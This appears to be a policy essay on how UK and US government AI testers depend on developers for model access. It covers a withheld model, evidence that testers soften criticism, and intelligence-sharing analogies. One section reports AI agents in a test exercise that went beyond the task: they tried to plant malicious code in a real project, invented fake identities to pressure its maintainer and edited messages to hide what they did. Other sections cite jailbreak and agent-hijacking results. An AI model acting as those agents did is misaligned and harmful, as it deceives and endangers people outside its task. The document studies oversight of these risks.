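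According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies were still pressing for strict control on 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked.

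Company sign-off has some justification, because a newcomer may misread a complicated system and an alarming error is hard to retract. But a right to sign off on a report is much broader than a right to correct mistakes, and under this arrangement the company also decides when an evaluator has learned enough to publish without sign-off.

OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. Stan writes that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say publicly when the cuts were large. The contracts OpenAI had published a year earlier gave it broader control, requiring its written approval before an assessor published anything.

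Both companies have since given evaluators access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

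These evaluators are private organisations that the companies choose, and in some cases pay, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about AISI and CAISI. But it suggests that a developer may let outsiders into its offices and still resist giving up control of their reports. One of the proposed restrictions would also work badly for government testers. Unlike private evaluators, they can't work at one company at a time, because they have to compare several companies' models, often in the same month.

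## What happened when British testers lost early access in 2026?

In September 2026 Anthropic launched a model without first letting AISI test it. Later that month news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The White House dropped the request in October.

### The June restrictions

The American government had already cut off foreign users once that summer. Anthropic released two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily block only foreigners, so it cut off all its customers.

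Lutnick's letter cited national security. The administration was worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Anthropic described as narrow. A US official told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). But Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, which had named it a supply-chain risk. The administration called the two matters unrelated, though Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly linked them.

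Downing Street asked for a British exemption. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a notice written for its Claude models and quoted by Willison (2026). To settle the matter, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

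The same month, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

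According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. A White House official disputed this, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control*).

### One model withheld, another shared

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, on 1 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners because its looser safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

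About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

AISI could still test Fable 5.1 once it was on sale. But it had lost the chance to report weaknesses before launch, and Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards could hide some of the model's abilities.

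OpenAI released its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, at about the same time, but it let AISI test the model first. So there was no general American block on AISI in early September, or at least OpenAI was not following one.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was further behind. After months of talks, it began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, three months after the model's release. By then, AISI had already published findings on the model. ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

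Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, an American review could not fully replace a British one, and users everywhere would lose some protection.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought the episode was "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that foreign institutes' early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

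Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, instead argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

All three were reacting to the Financial Times report, before anyone had reported a request from the White House.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said the government made the request "because they're American companies", and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

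A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

It is unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If that is right, AISI had already missed its chance to test those models before release by the time the story broke.

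On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access to their models. The newspaper credited private lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The Straits Times reported that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change. But Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

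Lobbying had failed in June, when Britain wanted an exemption for all its users. In the autumn it needed a much smaller favour, access for only one government institute.

### Why did Anthropic withhold the model?

American security policy is the best-supported explanation. The senior official gave it as the reason, and the same White House office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. Anthropic also wrote in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. A sensible argument for this policy is that a model good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start in fixing or exploiting them.

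However, the official's claim that the policy applied to every new frontier model is hard to reconcile with OpenAI giving GPT-6 Astra to AISI. American testers may have finished with the model first, or the official may have been describing a rule the White House had not applied consistently.

The wish to protect a national lead is harder to separate from security concerns. The phrase "because they're American companies" suggests such a wish, as does Trump's remark, cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift. This is evidence of attitudes, but no published document shows that American officials set out to keep Britain behind.

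Neither explanation fits the reversal well. If the US government needed to secure its own systems before partners saw a new model, it still had that need on 11 October. If it wanted to preserve its lead over Britain, it gave up quickly. Perhaps the administration preferred to go first but did not think this was worth a dispute with an ally.

Anthropic may also have made the decision itself. It had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story, which, as Stan summarises it, gives no date for the White House's request. Butcher writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Kommersant dates the American decision to late September, too late to explain why the model was withheld at its launch on 1 September. Either the White House had made its wishes known earlier or Anthropic had withheld the model without being asked.

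Even if nobody had asked, Anthropic could reasonably guess what the US government wanted. The June order had cut off all access to its two best models for more than two weeks. When Anthropic complied, Trump said it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). RUSI argued that a company the Pentagon had just named a supply-chain risk had little leverage to refuse a voluntary request. So Anthropic did not make the decision freely, even if it was formally the company's to make.

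A more troubling possibility is that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its August report on AI agents misbehaving during a test. The timing fits, but no official, employee or document in the published accounts supports the idea. The same report covered OpenAI's agents, yet OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. Anthropic also published its own review of four similar incidents on 9 September, so it was not trying to keep the subject quiet. This explanation can't be ruled out, because a company that wanted to punish a tester would probably not admit it, but there is no good reason to prefer it.

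On the available evidence, Anthropic most likely held the model back to suit the American government. It is still uncertain whether officials had asked it to do so before 1 September.

### What Britain said in public

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. According to eWeek, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI. In public, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" and pointed to the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra, but did not mention that AISI had missed a model.

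The government was equally careful not to criticise Washington. The closest its spokesperson came to complaining was to say that AI's risks cross borders and "no country can tackle them alone". The official who confirmed the White House request spoke anonymously.

Narayan was tougher on the industry as a whole after the dispute ended. According to Butcher, he planned to warn in a speech on 12 October that developers must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. But the legal change he was due to announce would set stricter rules on reporting AI-related breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure.

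David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked the Foreign Office whether it had talked to the US government about Anthropic pausing the release of its next model, and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister Chris Elmore replied on 3 December that AISI had "strong relationships" with developers, "including Anthropic", and was still testing the most capable models before deployment. He did not name those models or mention the loss of early access in September, though Reed had not asked about it.

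This restraint resembles how the Dutch and British services handled their disagreements with Washington in 2025. It may also have been good tactics, since Narayan was lobbying in private and a public row could have made it harder for the White House to back down. But it meant the public learned most of what it knew from leaks to newspapers.

### When the supplier has a government

The episode makes the comparison with intelligence liaison closer in one respect. AISI depends on developers for access to models, but a developer's home government can block that access for a foreign tester even when the company is willing to share.

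Washington had exercised similar control in March 2025, when it reportedly stopped Britain from passing American intelligence to Ukraine, but American agencies had produced that intelligence. The White House had not built Mythos 5.1, and in September no published rule gave it a say over who could test the model. It made a request to companies that had seen the effects of an order in June.

This limits what AISI can achieve by staying on good terms with developers. Neither a friendly relationship with Anthropic nor a promise of early access in a memorandum would bind the White House. When AISI's access was in danger, a minister had to lobby to win it back, much as governments settle disputes between their intelligence services. CAISI does not face this problem because it is part of the government that was setting the terms.

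AISI had one advantage over British ministers, who could not show after the Binyam Mohamed case whether the Americans had held anything back. AISI knew exactly what it had missed because Mythos 5.1 had a name and a launch date, and everyone else knew within about ten days.

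## Do government testers soften their criticism of developers?

British ministers chose their words carefully after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Outsiders have a harder time finding out whether AISI's scientists are equally careful when they write up a test, because they never see what a tester chose to leave out. They know what Robert Jervis cut from his CIA report on Iran only because he described it himself.

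Testers who want to stay welcome can also soften their criticism long before anyone drafts a report. They can choose tests that are unlikely to embarrass the developer, give up early on a promising attack, or report a flaw only by telephone. They may sincerely regard this as tact, or as a sensible use of a short testing window.

### What would count as evidence?

The most direct evidence of softening would be a draft that became gentler after the developer read it. The non-profit evaluator METR has shown how readers could check for this. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to anticipate them. METR published both versions and explained the differences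 in an appendix, so readers can judge whether it became milder because the report had improved or because Anthropic had complained.

Testimony from staff would also help, especially from those who have left and no longer need the developers' goodwill. Oliver Ilott made the best-known statement from AISI's side, that developers want to hear about problems, while he was still its director. It may be true, but a director who needed access to the next model would have had good reason to say it even if it were false.

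A third approach is to compare reports on models that testers need a company's permission to test with reports on models that anyone can download. If testers go easy on the companies whose permission they need, their reports on downloadable models should be harsher. The comparison works only if the flaws in both groups are about equally serious, because more serious flaws would justify harsher criticism anyway.

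### CAISI on Chinese and American models

CAISI has published at least four reports on Chinese models since September 2025. The first was the harshest. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones:

- When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
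- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey hostile instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

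CAISI's later reports were calmer in tone. It called Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly, and it acknowledged that V4 Pro cost less than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

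In July 2026, a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure the most those models could do. They disclosed this, but it meant that they tested only the Chinese model's safeguards. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models, which the assessment does not name, reached step 28.5. The higher score reflects well on their developers, but it also means that the models would be more dangerous if criminals used them.

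All these reports include American models mainly for comparison. They name some of the models, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro report gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But they tend to combine less flattering results. NIST's summary gives a single figure, 8%, for how often the American models complied with malicious requests, so a reader cannot tell which company did worst.

CAISI has published some findings about American products. It disclosed its attack on ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had quickly fixed the problem. In late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart jointly published reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

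The contrast between the reports on Chinese and American models is only weak evidence that testers soften their criticism of American developers. The gap between 94% and 8% is far too large for tone to explain, and other researchers can download DeepSeek's models and check the result. CAISI also cannot freely publish what it learns from an unreleased American model.

### Access or national interest?

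CAISI had another reason to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to do so. The plan also directs CAISI to assess American systems, but NIST mentions no instruction to publish those results.

Fear of losing access and loyalty to one's own country would both make CAISI gentler with American developers. They make different predictions in other cases:

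| Report | If testers fear losing access | If testers favour their own country |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on a closed American model | Mild | Mild |
| CAISI on an American open-weight model | As frank as on a Chinese model | Mild |
| CAISI on a Chinese open-weight model | Frank | Frank, or harsher than the findings justify |
| AISI on a closed American model | Mild | Frank |

American open-weight models would make a good test of whether CAISI softens its criticism, because CAISI can examine them without the developer's permission. CAISI included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its first report on DeepSeek, but only for comparison. Even a full report on gpt-oss would leave some doubt, since OpenAI also supplies CAISI with closed models and CAISI might not want to risk losing that access. An open-weight model from an American company that gives CAISI nothing else would be a better test.

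Loyalty and instructions from superiors explain CAISI's pattern at least as well as dependence on access does. CAISI's job includes defending American companies against foreign regulation, and the head of its department celebrates American dominance in AI. An official who wrote a scathing report about an American model might well get into trouble with the department before getting into trouble with the developer.

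AISI is a more informative case than CAISI because it needs American developers' permission just as much but has less reason to protect America's reputation. The British government is not quite neutral, however, because it wants these companies to invest in Britain.

### AISI's report on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent working on a hacking exercise had started attacking people outside the exercise. The agent was trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make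 them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of them it found 19 actions that went beyond the test, and it named the models responsible. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. This suggests that about a fifth of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often either model would behave like this elsewhere.

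AISI wrote that it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. OpenAI says that AISI informed it on 3 August. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) had reported the findings in the trade press by the morning of 5 August, so OpenAI had little time to negotiate the wording.

AISI publicly linked two models from developers that supply it to attempted fraud and sabotage, which is the best evidence that it does not simply protect those developers.

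It is still weaker evidence than it looks, because AISI could hardly have kept the incident quiet. The maintainer had seen the code, and AISI had to tell GitHub and the other people the agents had targeted. Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed similar incidents of their own shortly before, so the subject was no longer taboo. A better test would be whether AISI publishes an embarrassing finding that only it and the developer would otherwise know about.

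AISI also criticised itself more than the companies. It admitted setting up some tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. It had also given the agents open internet access without telling them not to deceive anyone, and it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. All three of its lessons are for organisations that run tests. It did not say what Anthropic or OpenAI should change about how they train their models.

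That could be a sign that AISI is holding back criticism, but there is an ordinary explanation. The incident happened on AISI's machines, after AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI wrote that it could do this because it is a "trusted testing partner". It has promised further analysis of the causes beyond its August post and said it intended to ask METR for an independent review.

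AISI has also said publicly that it has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. In one way this is harsher than the incident report, because the companies designed and advertise those safeguards. But the criticism applies to all the developers, so it embarrasses none of them in particular, and AISI would risk more by ranking them by name.

Reports that a model is alarmingly good at hacking are poor evidence of a tester's independence, because they can help the developer sell the model. There is no good evidence that incidents involving rogue agents were a stunt to show off the power of developers' new tools, but some commentators wondered whether they were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. What testers write about safeguards, company procedures and broken promises is better evidence of whether they soften their criticism, because few developers would want to advertise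 it.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR is not a government body, but it has criticised a developer in these areas. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

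Anthropic had the right to veto this review or black out any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, none of them to the conclusions.

Earlier criticism did not end METR's access either. Anthropic already had METR's unfavourable May review when it announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. In November METR published another disagreement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

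A sceptic could reply that METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times. It may have been right to agree, but readers cannot always check. In METR's companion assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its top-level conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders could not see much of the reasoning they would need to test those conclusions.

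METR's example shows that a major developer will sometimes tolerate public criticism from an evaluator it could have silenced. But the example doesn't automatically apply to AISI. METR has its own reputation to protect, and it can find other work if a developer drops it. A government institute also has to consider its ministers, who may have wider dealings with the same company.

### Reasons for suspicion

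Researchers who study auditing worry that testers may feel pressure to soften their findings even when no one threatens them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier argument by the researcher Meredith Whittaker that people who rely on industry for their tools feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. The paper counts an evaluator as independent only if it can choose what to test without the supplier's approval, publish freely, keep testing from one model to the next, and attack a system without risking its access. AISI fails to meet at least one of these conditions, because a developer can decline to hand over the next model.

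Adan and colleagues also studied three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, and found that some institutes depended on other institutes as well as on developers. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models, while others supplied tasks or translations. Kenya's institute, the only African member, wrote test tasks about fraud and phishing and translated data into Swahili, but there is no evidence that it ran a model itself. A small institute may therefore need to stay on good terms with both the developer and the larger institute.

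Brundage and colleagues are concerned that a company could shop around for an auditor likely to be favourable, and that people move between auditors and developers. They recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions. Someone who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to soften criticism of it, even if their current employer has none. Competition for specialists makes this a plausible worry for government institutes too.

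Friendship can also lead testers to soften their criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties. Its disclosure is the closest thing to staff testimony in this debate, but it describes relationships and does not identify any finding that someone toned down.

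More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published after developers promised to admit outsiders. They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on what they find, and disclose the terms of their access. The signatories probably made these demands because they expect evaluators to face pressure, though many of them work in the field and would benefit from stronger rights.

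These arguments are about incentives, and they include no example of a finding that AISI or CAISI softened. Adan and colleagues, for example, assessed whether evaluators can act independently, not whether any had given in to pressure. Still, depending on developers for access can make testers less willing to criticize them, even if no developer ever punishes a tester. Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 in September to suit the White House, but AISI researchers could not be sure of that, and they had just seen how suddenly early access could end.

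Testers may also write cautiously because the science is weak. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at passing safety tests. Testers who write "we found no evidence of" something and then add a page of caveats may be describing the limits of their methods as honestly as they can.

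On the public evidence, fear of losing access is unlikely to have softened AISI's criticism much, because AISI has published damaging findings that name its suppliers' models. Slight softening is quite possible, and would show in which tests AISI chose, how directly it criticised companies' decisions, and how readily it ranked one developer below another. It is hard to say how much of CAISI's gentler treatment of American models comes from the same fear, because its instructions and national loyalties would lead it to write much the same reports.

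### What developers get from testers

Developers have their own reasons to work closely with testers, so the dependence is not entirely one-sided. The most important reason is credibility. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the private material and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Their independence serves Anthropic's interests, because praise from an evaluator that never criticises anyone adds little to a developer's credibility.

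Government testers also do skilled work for developers at taxpayers' expense, including classified tests that no company could run itself. A developer that shuts them out may learn about its model's flaws only when criminals exploit them.

Cooperation can also make a law seem less necessary. Kalkar and colleagues write that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators in September 2026 in response to growing public and political pressure. They cite a poll in which 86% of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed AI development. In July Illinois passed a law that requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. A company on good terms with AISI or CAISI can argue more convincingly that voluntary testing works. Gyges thinks that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

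In the United States, developers may also want to sell to the government. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help evaluate AI models for purchase by the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies. A developer that refused to cooperate with CAISI might be at a disadvantage in those sales.

Testers have some bargaining power. A developer that cut off AISI after a harsh report would lose free advice, invite bad publicity and strengthen the case for compulsory testing. It would also stand out if its rivals kept cooperating. OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the incident report that named GPT-5.6 Sol.

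But AISI depends on Anthropic more than Anthropic depends on AISI. AISI can't study Anthropic's next model without Anthropic's cooperation, whereas Anthropic can get advice from CAISI, METR or a firm that it pays. It has already engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Experts told Reuters that companies choosing their own reviewers is itself a concern.

The developers' needs also protect private criticism better than public criticism. A company that wants its software fixed needs testers to be blunt in private, but not in public. To gain credibility from the tests, it needs readers to know that testing took place and to trust the testers, which requires them to publish occasional criticism but not every finding. Mutual need is therefore a fairly good reason to expect testers to keep their access, but a weaker reason to expect them to publish everything they find.

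### How much would withheld findings matter?

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate what readers lose when testers keep findings to themselves. Suppose that 30% of new models have a serious flaw, and that testers find 70% of these flaws and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 300 are flawed, and testers find the flaw in 210 and miss it in 90.

| Out of 1,000 models | Testers publish every finding | Testers withhold half |
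|---|---|---|
| Flawed, with published criticism | 210 | 105 |
| Flawed, without published criticism | 90 | 195 |
| Sound, without published criticism | 700 | 700 |
| Chance that a model without criticism is flawed | 90 of 790, about 11% | 195 of 895, about 22% |

If testers publish everything they find, a report without criticism should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 11%. If they withhold half of what they find, the estimate should fall only to about 22%. A reader who wrongly assumes full publication will therefore underestimate the chance by half. A reader who thinks the two cases are equally likely should estimate about 17%.

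Better tests would not make up for the withheld findings. If testing found 90% of flaws, the chance of a flaw would be about 4% with full publication but about 19% with half the findings withheld, barely below the 22% with the weaker test.

The calculation assumes that a flaw remains in the model after testers find it. If developers repaired every flaw that testers reported privately, only the 90 missed ones would remain, and a model without published criticism would have about a 10% chance of a flaw even if testers published only half their findings. Secrecy would then do users little harm. This reasoning applies to a software bug that a company can fix in a day, but not to a safeguard that keeps failing or a model that attacks strangers to finish a task, because nobody yet knows how to repair these reliably.

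## What makes a recipient less dependent on its supplier?

Intelligence services have long worked with partners they need but do not fully trust. The political scientist James Walsh argues that services can make this safer by gaining the power to inspect a partner's work. AISI and CAISI have no such power over developers, but governments and evaluators are trying several substitutes.

### Walsh's theory of oversight

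Walsh's *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* starts with the ways a partner can break a promise to share intelligence. A supplier can invent or alter a report, withhold one because the recipient might use it in ways the supplier opposes, or claim better sources than it has. A recipient can pass a report to someone the supplier did not approve, or lose it to a spy within its own ranks.

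States usually deter cheating by watching each other and by damaging cheats' reputations. Secrecy makes both difficult. A recipient seldom sees how its partner obtained a report, and it can't publicly accuse the partner of lying without revealing what the two had shared. Dividing the work saves money but makes cheating more harmful, because a service that has left a subject to its partner has little intelligence of its own on that subject.

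Walsh's answer is hierarchy, an arrangement in which one state directs and inspects part of another's intelligence work and gives it something valuable in return. Suppose that a partner's reports are worth 10 units to the recipient, that a deception would do 40 units of harm, and that the chance of one is 30%. The expected loss is 12, which is more than the reports are worth, so the recipient should refuse them. If oversight takes resources worth 3 units and cuts the chance of deception to 10%, the expected loss falls to 4 and the recipient has a net gain of 3. It can use part of that gain to persuade the partner to accept inspection.

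*Intelligence Sharing for Counter-Insurgency* (Walsh, 2008), a study of American cooperation with South Vietnam, describes how a stronger state oversees its partner's agencies. The stronger state places staff in those agencies, usually as technical advisers, who see whether the agencies do what their leaders have promised. It also pays for some of the partner's work, demands accounts that show what the partner is really doing, and can withdraw the money if the partner cheats.

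### American control of Gehlen's organisation

Walsh's main example is the forerunner of the BND, the German service that later handled Curveball. Reinhard Gehlen, who ran the German army's intelligence on the eastern front in the Second World War, hid copies of his files on the Soviet Union. According to the Congressional Research Service, he used them after his surrender to win American support for a new German intelligence organisation.

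The Americans badly needed what Gehlen offered, because they lacked even basic facts about the Soviet military. His staff questioned thousands of eastern Europeans in refugee camps, recruited agents in the east and later operated listening posts. But some of the staff were former Nazis, whom an enemy could blackmail, and American officials feared that Soviet agents had infiltrated the organisation. The CIA also doubted West Germany's loyalty, and warned in one report that few Germans would hesitate to play the two superpowers off against each other if this might reunite their country.

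The US Army and then the CIA therefore ran the organisation directly. After West Germany became a state in 1949, the CIA loosened its control only a little. It continued to:

- decide what intelligence the organisation should collect
- keep American staff in every department
- receive all the organisation's reports and evaluations
- demand the names of its personnel, which caused particular friction with Gehlen

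The CIA also barred the organisation from collecting intelligence inside West Germany. Meanwhile, US Army intelligence secretly monitored it.

Both sides gained from this. The United States received intelligence on Soviet forces, including the Soviet air force during the Berlin airlift, without building a complete service of its own in Germany. West Germany got American money, new listening posts and eventually an independent intelligence service. In a less creditable concession, the Americans also stopped insisting on thorough checks for war criminals. Dozens of Gehlen's staff had served in the Gestapo or the SD, the Nazi party's intelligence service.

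Walsh accepts that occupying Germany made control easier for the United States, but he points out that the Americans could have done the work themselves and instead paid Germans to do it, so the occupation alone may not explain these terms. South Vietnam supports his argument, because American power over that country barely changed while the American interest in controlling its intelligence rose and fell with the expected gains and with doubts about its reliability.

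It is less clear that oversight made the reports more truthful. Walsh wanted to explain why states accept such arrangements, and he relied mostly on American documents. James Critchfield, who investigated the organisation for the CIA, later judged its intelligence on the Soviet bloc at least as good as that of the Western powers, but nobody can say how good it would have been without the American staff.

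American control ended soon after West Germany joined NATO in 1955, and the organisation became the BND. By 2000 the BND could refuse to let the CIA question Curveball. Webb's (2010) review of Walsh's later book, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, points out a weakness in the theory, which is that the United States is not the dominant party when it badly needs something that few partners can supply, whatever its resources. AISI is in much the same position with Anthropic and OpenAI.

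### What American agencies changed after Curveball

An agency that can't inspect its partner can still collect more intelligence itself. In *Collection*, another chapter of its 2005 report, the Silberman-Robb Commission found that American agencies had gathered "far too little information" on many of the most important subjects. An agency can compare the intelligence it collects with its partner's reports, and the partner can't attach conditions to that intelligence. But independent collection is slow and expensive, and no agency can have its own informants everywhere. The Congressional Research Service accepts that some reliance on partners is unavoidable, and is more critical of the 1990s decision to rely on them to save money.

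Insisting on direct access to a partner's source costs less money but may reduce the partner's goodwill. Such access can become routine between close allies. Under the UKUSA agreement of 1946, which set up British and American sharing of signals intelligence, the United States stationed many of its own staff in Britain and British territories. Walsh writes that this gave the Americans direct access to most of the raw material.

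When neither remedy is possible, an agency can at least tell its readers how little it knows about a source. In October 2007 the Director of National Intelligence ordered analysts to include consistent information about the sources behind their judgements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*. A later version of the order, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out what this involves:

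- An endnote must name the country of any partner service that supplied a report.
- A description of the source can cover his access, motives and possible bias, and whether anyone has validated him.
- A summary should explain the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, and which ones really corroborate each other.

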